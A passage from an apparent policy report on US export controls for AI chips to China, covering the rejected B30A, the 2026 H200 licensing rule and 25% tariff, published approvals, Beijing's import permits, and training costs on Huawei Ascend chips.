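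Smuggled B300 servers sold in China for only about 1.1 times the American price in late 2025, so the B30A would have offered Chinese buyers volume and a warranty rather than a lower price. IFP expected smugglers to bring in the equivalent of 276,000 B300s in 2026. In its most conservative scenario for legal sales, Chinese companies would buy 26% of Nvidia's planned output, or about 1.1 million B300-equivalents. America would then acquire between 3 and 4 times as much new computing power as China, down from about 11 times. Two B30As use as much silicon and memory as one B300, so if factories could not expand, every pair sold to China would leave one fewer B300 for everyone else. That might have raised costs for developers in other countries.

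Supporters of the sale hoped it would take customers from Huawei and slow China's own chip industry. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand anyway, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese companies whatever Washington did. Beijing's H20 ban supports the second point. IFP also expected the ban to be short-lived, but so far that has been wrong for the H20.

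In November 2025, the Trump administration decided not to allow sales of the B30A to China. The H20 remained the strongest American data-centre chip licensed for sale there, but Chinese regulators did not want companies to buy it.

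## December 2025 to November 2026: H200 licences with a tariff and a volume limit

In December 2025, a month after his administration refused to let China have the B30A, Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell another chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 dates from 2024 and matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. A developer that could buy H200s at the normal price would pay about 1.5 times as much for a training run as one using B300s, or 1.7 to 1.8 times as much if it also covered the 25%. A developer using H20s would pay 4 to 5 times as much. But few H200s reached Chinese data centres, because buyers needed permission from both Beijing and Washington, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

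### The January 2026 rule

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 15 January, set out the terms. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, is just under the TPP limit. The B300 exceeds both limits, and the B30A would have exceeded the TPP limit.

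The new policy covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. Officials still presume they will deny a licence if the chips would ship directly from another country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring every chip to the United States first. There, an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application claims. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

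The rule also limits exports of each chip model to China and Macau to 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Shipments are measured in TPP, and the American total runs from the chip's first American sale to the date of the application. Nvidia can therefore send China one H200 for every two it has sold in the United States. A chip with no American sales has a quota of zero, so Nvidia could not use this route for a model designed only for China, as the H800 and the H20 were.

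The size of the H200 quota depends on Nvidia's American sales, for which there is only a rough upper bound. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that Nvidia made 2.5 million H100s and H200s in 2024 and 160,000 in 2025. If all of them had been H200s sold to American customers, China's quota at the end of 2025 would have been 1.33 million chips. The real quota must have been well below that, and it grows slowly because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

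The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that the chips will not go to military users. The buyer has to describe its physical security and how it screens remote users. If a Chinese cloud company rents out its H200s, neither the company nor its customers may share the weights, or parameters, of a model trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a developer who trains on rented H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with V3.

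### How an import tariff reaches an export

On 14 January 2026, Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), which puts a 25% duty on a narrow class of chips and on products that contain them. Nvidia owes the duty when it brings an H200 into the United States, where the chip has to be tested before Nvidia exports it to China under the licence.

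Normally an importer who re-exports goods can reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out, because a duty on chips that only pass through the country would otherwise raise almost nothing. It also stops importers from avoiding the duty through foreign trade zones, where companies can store or process goods before paying duty. BIS requires the laboratory to test the chips within American customs territory, which generally excludes those zones.

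The tariff exempts most chips that stay in the United States, including those for data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, factories and public agencies. It applies only to chips in two ranges. One is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200, and the other is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200, which fits the MI325X. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, infers from these ranges and exemptions that the tariff exists to collect Washington's share of sales to China.

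The duty would not apply to an H100. It has the H200's arithmetic speed but only about 3,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, so it falls outside the first window while still qualifying for case-by-case review. It would be nearly as good for training, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory. The approvals that Congress later published covered H200s and MI325Xs, so nobody seems to have avoided the duty this way.

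The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15% revenue share on the H20, because Congress has authorised the president to tax imports that threaten national security. The proclamation's reasoning is still awkward, because it justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips but exempts nearly all the chips Americans depend on.

### What a run costs on H200s

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published its estimate on 7 December 2025, shortly before news broke that the H200 sales would go ahead. It compared clusters that do the same number of 8-bit operations a second. A server with eight B300s does 36,000 trillion a second and one with eight H200s does 16,000 trillion, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers.

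1. **Servers.** IFP assumed that purchase prices have the same ratio as cloud rents. A B300 server rented for $41.24 an hour and an H200 server for $22.58. Renting 2.25 H200 servers cost $50.81, or 1.23 times as much as one B300 server.
2. **Network.** The cost of connecting the chips rises with their number, so it is 2.25 times as high.
3. **Energy.** An H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and a B300 server 15.1. The H200 cluster therefore uses 1.52 times as much power.

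The weights are those that IFP used for the B30A.

| Part of the cost | Share in a B300 cluster | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Network | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

IFP rounds the extra cost to "around 50%". The example run, which costs about $49 million on owned B300s, would cost $71 million to $74 million on H200s. As with the B30A, the network accounts for a large part of the difference.

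The estimate assumes that both clusters achieve the same share of their peak speed. An H200 has about a third more memory bandwidth for each operation than a B300, so it should be held up less by its memory. But an H200 cluster has more than twice as many chips exchanging results, which could slow it down. If the B300 cluster reached 35% of its peak, the multiple would be about 1.7 with the H200 cluster at 30% and under 1.3 with the H200 cluster at 40%.

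Number format matters more. The B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers at three times its 8-bit speed, while the H200 does not support formats below 8 bits. If developers could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, they would need 6.75 H200 servers to match one B300 server, and the same calculation gives a cost multiple of 4.4. IFP's estimate that the H200 cluster would have 20% of the B300 cluster's price-performance in that case implies a multiple of 5.

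In late 2025 most developers still trained with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit training was only starting to spread. Nvidia had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality, but IFP found no company using the method for a leading model. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that cannot train in 4 bits. IFP expected some developers to try 4-bit training during 2026, and any that succeeded would have widened their lead over developers limited to H200s.

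Newer chips also widen the gap. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. If computing per dollar kept doubling every two years, the multiple would have grown from 1.5 to about 2.1 in the year after IFP's estimate.

### Adding the tariff

The duty, like a smuggler's markup, raises only the price of the chips. If the buyer pays the whole duty, that price rises by 25%. When chips make up 50% of the cluster's cost, this adds 12.5% to the total and raises the multiple from 1.5 to 1.69. When they make up 70%, the multiple rises to 1.76. The multiple is therefore about 1.7 to 1.8, and the example run costs about $83 million to $88 million.

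The duty also applies to products that contain the chips, so Nvidia would owe it on the full value of any complete servers it brought in for testing. Servers make up about 60% of the H200 cluster's cost in IFP's calculation, so applying the duty to their full value still gives about 1.7.

In April 2026, smuggled B300 servers cost about 1.8 times the American price, so using a licensed H200 cluster instead would not have saved a developer much. By October, smuggled servers cost 4.4 times the American price, and a developer who could get licensed H200s would have paid far less.

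### Who bears the tariff when chips are scarce

A tariff does not always raise the price that the buyer pays, but it does if Nvidia can sell as many H200s as Chinese buyers want, because Nvidia then has no reason to accept less from them than from other customers. If an H200 sells for $30,000, roughly what IFP's comparison with the B300 implies, the duty is $7,500. Nvidia would charge Chinese buyers $37,500, and they would bear the whole duty.

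When licences and import permits fix the number of chips, scarcity sets the price inside China, as it would have under a country cap. On 21 October 2026, a Chinese university's procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $62,500) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is more than twice the assumed price, though a large buyer would probably pay less per card.

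Suppose an H200 is worth $62,500 in China. If Nvidia charges $37,500, the licensed buyer pays the duty but still owns a chip worth $25,000 more than it cost. If Nvidia charges the full $62,500, the duty comes out of its own profit, because nobody will pay more. Either way, the duty changes neither the number of chips that arrive nor their market value. It moves part of the scarcity value to the US Treasury, from the buyer in the first case and from Nvidia in the second. Nvidia's contract prices would show which happened.

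A developer without a permit pays the market price regardless of who bears the duty. If chips cost $62,500 each and make up the same 50% to 70% of the cluster's cost, its cost multiple is about 2.3 to 2.6. Server prices suggest a multiple of about 3. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, describes an offer in late October of more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s. The same server cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, close to the American price, so its price roughly tripled during the year in which Washington was licensing the chip.

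### 879,868 approvals

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence information that companies had submitted in confidence. Chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, about one in four, between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

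The table combines Inquisitr's totals with the split between suppliers in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The last column assumes that each buyer put all its chips in one cluster and that every chip was as fast as an H200, although the MI325X is about a third faster according to its specifications.

| Buyer | Nvidia H200s | AMD MI325Xs | Total | Example run on all the chips |
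|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 | 11 days |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 | 11 days |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 | 17 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none reported | 75,000 | 22 days |
| Baidu | not reported | not reported | 43,000 | 39 days |
| BYD | not reported | not reported | 4,000 | 14 months |
| Other buyers | | | about 358,000 | |

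The figure of 75,000 recurs so often that officials probably used it as the limit on how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier. That would have been enough for a large developer. With the chips from one supplier alone, it could finish the example run in about three weeks, though the largest runs of 2026 were much bigger.

Requests for 3.4 million chips probably far exceeded what the 50% limit allowed, so BIS's approval of only a quarter of them does not necessarily mean it doubted the buyers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the approvals were "not that many" and did not suggest that officials were approving everything.

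Critics objected to some of the buyers. The Pentagon lists Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as alleged Chinese military companies, though it added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. The four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. According to Inquisitr, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said two firms named in Nvidia's applications were fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. He did not say BIS had approved sales to them.

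### From approval to delivery

Every approved order in the records, dated 11 May, was still marked "approved, not shipped". Reuters found the same that month. About ten Chinese companies had American clearance to buy the H200 and none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. An Nvidia spokesman later said the American review and licensing process had taken more than half a year. The largest training runs double in size in about that time.

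Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. The figure covers every licensed Hopper chip, not just the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). If all the chips were H200s at $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the duty came to about $600 million, compared with the $9 million that a 15% share of the H20 sales would have raised.

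On 17 November Nvidia told analysts that it was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, made the announcement and gave no reason. BIS had issued its remote access rule the day before.

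Her announcement does not affect AMD's licences for at least 225,000 MI325Xs. Chinese companies had also been buying weaker hardware that needs no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### Beijing's permits as a second licence

Nvidia had little business left in China when it stopped shipping H200s there. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to import them, and Beijing withheld it for large orders because it was wary of depending on American technology.

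In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models).

The smaller of the American and Chinese allowances determines how many chips a developer gets. Washington had approved up to 75,000 H200s for each of the largest buyers, but by early November several of them had obtained only about 10,000 each. The example run would take 167 days with 10,000 chips, compared with 22 days with 75,000. When Beijing's limit is the lower one, raising the American quota or relaxing the American conditions does not give developers more chips or shorten their runs.

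Beijing's permits also determine which companies benefit from the chip shortage. Restricting the chips to training reserves the few available for the work where Chinese processors are the poorest substitute, but it may leave a company without enough chips to run the model it has trained.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to admit them. At $30,000 each, they are worth about $18 billion. Each month of waiting costs their owners $150 million in interest at 10%, plus $375 million in lost use, based on a four-year working life. In 84 days, those chips could have completed thirty training runs the size of the example.

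### Whether the numbers fit together

The sales figure fits the reports of deliveries. If three to eight large companies each received about 10,000 H200s, then 30,000 to 80,000 chips reached the mainland that way, plus small quantities through intermediaries. Revenue of $2.4 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or fewer if it includes other Hopper products. Kessler's description of the July shipments as very few is consistent with both. Chinese companies therefore probably received tens of thousands of H200s, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

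The stock in Hong Kong is harder to explain. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so licensed chips stored there had already counted against the licensed volume. AMD's approvals account for at least 225,000 of the 879,868 chips, leaving at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. Unless BIS granted more licences after May, the chips in Hong Kong and on the mainland together would have used nearly all of Nvidia's share.

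Nvidia's revenue does not match the 600,000 figure either. Selling that many chips to Chinese customers would have brought in about $18 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion. A company normally books a sale when control of the goods passes to the customer, so Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the stock. Someone would also have paid about $4.5 billion in duty to bring the chips through the United States for testing, a large sum to risk on goods that Beijing might never admit. Some of the chips may have come by other routes, or the two sources may have overestimated the total. Until Nvidia explains who owns the stock, the 600,000 is the least reliable of these figures.

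### The case for selling and the case against

Kessler defended the policy in January, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had lobbied for the sales, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia earns money from the sales, but the strength of the argument depends on whether an H200 sold in China takes the place of a Chinese chip.

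IFP argued, as it had for the B30A, that each H200 would add to China's total AI computing power, because China would make far less than its companies wanted. It estimated that China would make only 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026.

IFP then forecast how much more computing power the United States would gain than China in 2026. It assumed Chinese companies would spend as much on H200 clusters as they would have spent on B30As and get 70% as much computing for the money. It also included up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies and some smuggled Blackwell chips. Its nine scenarios varied Chinese demand and the flexibility of chip supply. The table gives the American total as a multiple of the Chinese one.

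| | If developers use 8-bit arithmetic | If developers use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No American exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 6.7 |

IFP's summary gives 1.2 instead of 1.3 at the low end. The advantage is larger in the second column because American companies own most of the Blackwell chips that can do 4-bit arithmetic. Without exports, the lead is large partly because the Chinese total is small, so a modest number of imported chips changes the ratio greatly.

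These forecasts were for unlimited sales, which never happened. Measured by 8-bit speed, the 879,868 approved chips equal about 390,000 B300s, more than the 276,000 that IFP expected smugglers to bring in during 2026. The chips that Chinese companies probably received equal at most about 36,000. IFP expected strong Chinese demand because Beijing had not restricted the H200 at the time. Judging by prices in China, demand was strong, but IFP was wrong to expect Beijing to leave the chip unrestricted. Huang and Kessler's hope that sales would keep Chinese developers on American hardware also remains untested, because tens of thousands of chips are too few to do that.

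### Chips that other buyers did not get

As with the B30A, making H200s for China can leave fewer chips for other buyers and raise the cost of training elsewhere. IFP makes this claim only for periods when supply is tight. The H200 and Blackwell chips use the same TSMC manufacturing process and compete for much of the same high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity.

An H200 uses one processor die and six stacks of memory, while a B300 uses two dies and eight larger stacks. When processor silicon is the bottleneck, two H200s displace one B300 and provide about 12% less 8-bit computing speed. When memory stacks are the bottleneck, four H200s displace three B300s and the loss is about 40%, although the B300's larger stacks make this an overestimate. At those rates, making 80,000 H200s for China leaves other buyers with 40,000 to 60,000 fewer B300s.

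That is a small quantity for Nvidia, which reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October. The effect on rents elsewhere was probably too small to notice. But Nvidia faced a supply limit. Kress told analysts that business lost under the remote access rule would not reduce total revenue because so many orders for newer chips were waiting.

The safeguards against displacement in BIS's January rule cover American buyers but not developers elsewhere, such as those in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi. An exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American customers' orders or divert foundry capacity (the production lines of contract chipmakers such as TSMC) from chips for American users. The foundry commitment also does not cover memory, which other companies make in their own factories.

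If Reuters' sources are right that 600,000 H200s are stored in Hong Kong, that stock would be a much larger loss. If Nvidia made those chips while its suppliers were running at full capacity, developers elsewhere went without 300,000 to 450,000 B300s.

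## 2024 to 2026: training on Chinese-made chips

A Chinese developer who cannot get H200s can buy a Chinese chip, usually from Huawei's Ascend line. This limits how much an American licence can add to the cost of a training run, because developers have no reason to pay more for a foreign chip than the same work costs on a domestic one. A tariff, a fee or a smuggler's markup can therefore raise the cost multiple only as far as the multiple on domestic chips. The limit holds as long as developers can buy enough domestic chips and finish a run on them.

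### The Ascend 910C and the H200

The Institute for Progress (IFP) compared the H200 with the Ascend 910C, which it considered China's best chip in December 2025. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth, or about 16% and 32% more per dollar. Those figures imply that an H200 costs about 14% more than a 910C (1.32 ÷ 1.16). If an H200 costs $30,000, a 910C costs about $26,000.

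The 910C's power use is less certain. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its predecessor, the 910B. The paper relies on outside estimates that the 910B performs 376 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 400 watts. The 910C is about twice as fast, so it would draw about 800 watts if it were equally efficient.

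| | Ascend 910C | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | about 750 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | about 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Power (watts) | about 800, inferred from the 910B | about 700 |
| Implied price | about $26,000 | $30,000 |

The 910C would use 40% to 50% more electricity for the same work. At the earlier price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that adds only about $2 million to the cost of the example run.

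A 25% tariff, passed on in full, would make the H200 about 8% more expensive than the 910C per unit of processing power (1.25 ÷ 1.16). But it takes 132 of the 910Cs to match 100 H200s, and each one needs a network connection. In IFP's H200 cluster, servers make up about 60% of the cost, the network 30% and energy 10%. If server prices follow chip prices, a 910C cluster of the same speed costs 1.16 times as much for servers, 1.32 times for the network and about 1.45 times for energy, or 1.24 times overall. The tariff raises the cost of the H200 cluster by only 13% to 18%, so that cluster is still slightly cheaper. The 910C's cost multiple against the B300 is about 1.9.

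### From peak speed to finished runs

That multiple assumes that both chips achieve the same share of their peak speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as the H100, according to McGuire, so one H100 was equivalent to 1.67 of the 910C chips.

Huawei's own results allow a rougher comparison. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its Pangu team described training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, apparently 910Bs. The team simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the chip, and rewrote the software that moves data between chips. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on 4,000 chips to 30.0% on 6,000. The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip.

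DeepSeek-V3 has a similar number of parameters to Huawei's model and also sends each token to eight experts. Its H800s averaged about 1,540 tokens a second each, 6.3 times as many as Huawei's chips. The H800's higher peak speed explains a factor of about 2.5, and DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic explains part of the rest. The gap doesn't show up in the utilisation figures, since V3 also reached about 30% of its chips' 16-bit peak. Huawei probably counts more operations per token than the rule of thumb used to estimate V3's utilisation.

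If a 910C does twice the work of a 910B, the three comparisons give very different costs:

| Basis of comparison | 910Cs needed per H200 | Cost multiple against the B300 | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 1.32 | 1.9 | $90 million |
| DeepSeek's finding, as McGuire reports it | 1.67 | 2.3 | $115 million |
| Tokens processed, V3 against Pangu Ultra MoE | 3.2 | 4.5 | $220 million |

The last row is the least certain because it compares different models, teams and number formats, and Huawei's software has had more than a year to improve since then.

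Prices in China provide a check on the middle row. If a 910C does 60% of an H200's work, a buyer should pay up to about $54,000 to $64,000 for an H200 before switching to 910Cs. The Chinese university that bought H200s in October 2026 paid about $62,500 each. But smuggled B300 servers cost 4.4 times the American price that month, well above the ceiling of 2.3 times. Buyers at that price either expected Ascends to perform as badly as in the last row or could not get enough of them.

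### Redesigning the model for the chip

The largest recent run with a published account is China Telecom's. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the company's laboratory pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, on 8,192 910Cs. The 910C's "Cube" units are strong at multiplying large matrices, but its memory bandwidth and its "Vector" units, which handle most other arithmetic, are weaker.

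A model with many thin layers spends more time on operations the 910C handles badly, such as normalising numbers and routing tokens. The laboratory therefore replaced a 60-layer design with one of 45 layers, made each expert a third wider and sent each token to eight experts instead of six. Total and active parameters stayed about the same, and training ran about 10% faster. Dropping pipeline parallelism, in which groups of chips hold different layers and pass work along a line, added another 16.1%. If the two gains are independent, they combine to about 28%, roughly enough to cancel the 910C's 24% cost disadvantage on paper. But both are gains over the laboratory's own earlier set-up, and a developer using Nvidia chips can tune its software too.

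The run was probably small. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as V3 was, it took about 1.5×10^24 operations, or 3% of the example run. The example run would occupy the same 8,192 chips for 270 days at the 910C's rated speed and 340 days at the speed DeepSeek found.

Most of the published evidence of the model's quality comes from China Telecom. The Chinese organisation SuperCLUE ranked the model third of six in each of two tests, on programming and AI agents, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). An earlier China Telecom paper, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), describes scaling models to a trillion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the new run was not a one-off.

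### Failed runs and unfinished plans

Huawei's chips are less reliable than American ones, according to IFP, because their software is prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. IFP reports that Beijing made DeepSeek, which owned H800s, work with Huawei, and that DeepSeek then failed to complete a training run. Laboratories rarely publish failures, so the documented runs make training look more reliable than it is. If one run in four failed completely, a developer would pay for 1.33 runs on average to get one model, and a cost multiple of 2.3 would become 3.1.

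Chinese chips have done better at running finished models than at training them, Feng (2026) reported in June in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. That month, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from its main data, and it can be a tiny part of the training work, as it was for V3.

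DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which relays a Chinese newspaper's report based on unnamed industry sources. V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model pre-trained on Huawei chips, according to a Russian report, *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). Alibaba has publicly gone further. It is training its next models on chips from its own T-Head unit and expects most future ones to use only domestic chips, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. A successful V5 would be better evidence of what Chinese chips can do than any run so far, because it could be compared with DeepSeek's earlier training on H800s.

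### Factories, machines and memory

Huawei cannot simply make more chips to meet demand. It is shut out of TSMC's factories and depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American and allied controls also keep the most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that SMIC prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of each working chip.

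McGuire argues that the equipment controls have held SMIC at 7 nm, a generation Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. He points out that Huawei's Ascend 950, planned for 2026, has a lower TPP than the 910C, and suggests that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Some or all of the earlier Ascend chips may contain silicon from TSMC, which illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

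The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), under American export controls since December 2024, is a tighter limit than the supply of dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips even if each used two, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, plans to start producing HBM3E, the type used in the H200. Only 20% to 30% of its output is usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. These yields come from two unnamed people in a Reuters report, which The Standard published as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If both companies spent the same on each unit they started, a usable CXMT unit would cost 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as one from SK Hynix. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the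 normal price. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships chips with its own HBM design without saying who makes it.

Reuters also reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. If chips make up 50% to 70% of the cost of a 910C cluster, the increase raises the multiple from 2.3 to between 2.6 and 3.2. Restrictions on memory therefore raise the maximum price buyers will pay for an H200 or a smuggled B300.

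Huawei says demand exceeds what it can supply. It estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but gave no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Chan cites a market estimate that Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for about half of that. Market share is a poor measure of supply here because Washington and Beijing were both limiting Nvidia's sales.

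### How much computing power China gained in 2026

Grunewald, co-author of the earlier smuggling estimate, added up China's expected chip supply for 2026 by route and got about 320,000 B300-equivalents. Expected H200 imports made up most of that total, or at least 160,000. The H200s that seem to have reached Chinese buyers equal at most about 36,000 B300s. Using that figure instead cuts the total by nearly 40% or more, to below 200,000. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, they would add about 270,000 B300-equivalents, which would more than make up the difference.

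The remainder, under 160,000 for all other routes, is lower than some other estimates would suggest:

| Route in 2026 | Basis | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | IFP: 1% to 2% of American output | 70,000 to 135,000 |
| Chinese production | McGuire: one million Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs | about 270,000 |
| Smuggling | IFP's forecast from 2025 | 276,000 |
| H200 imports | Deliveries up to November | 36,000 or fewer |

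The first row takes American output to be the 6.75 million chips that McGuire assumes for Nvidia and treats each as a B300. The second row uses 8-bit speeds, taking the Ascend 950's as half its published 4-bit speed. McGuire chose figures at the high end of public estimates to show that Huawei would fall short even then. The one million Huawei chips he assumes would provide less than 3% of Nvidia's computing power. IFP made its smuggling forecast before enforcement tightened and prices rose, so the forecast is probably too high.

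The type of chip matters as well as the number made. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the 950PR is mainly for running finished models, according to a Huawei press release published by Vietnam Investment Review as *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026). The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1,600 gigabytes a second, half the 910C's. The 950DT, which Huawei designed for training, has 4,000 gigabytes a second.

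In September 2026 Huawei was installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards for training. If the cards matched the 950PR's arithmetic speed and ran at 35% of peak, the cluster could finish the example run in about two weeks. Huawei has not yet shown that a cluster of that size can train a single model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026 Chan judged that China's best models were "several months or more" behind the leading American ones, in areas from mathematics and code to long tasks for AI agents. He attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. Some of the lag would therefore remain even if Washington approved every chip export.

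Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a gap in scores also shrinks when both sides approach the top of a test, and it does not measure how much computing power either side used. A six-month lag equals one doubling in the size of the largest training runs, but the supply figures suggest a far larger difference in chips. Chinese laboratories have evidently made up for much of that difference.

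Chan lists several ways they may have done so, including better software, smuggled chips, rented computers abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The software methods include mixture-of-experts designs like V3's and the 4-bit number storage used by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They also include DeepSeek's sparse attention, which relates each token to only selected parts of a long text. Many of these methods save more when running a model than when training it. In China Telecom's simulations, combining sparse attention with a method for reusing its selections let the system process long prompts 4.7 times as fast, but this does not shorten pre-training to the same degree.

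American developers can also read the published methods and use them on better chips, so software narrows the gap only until rivals copy it. Distillation directly reduces training costs, but Chan thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress.

### Did the controls slow or spur innovation?

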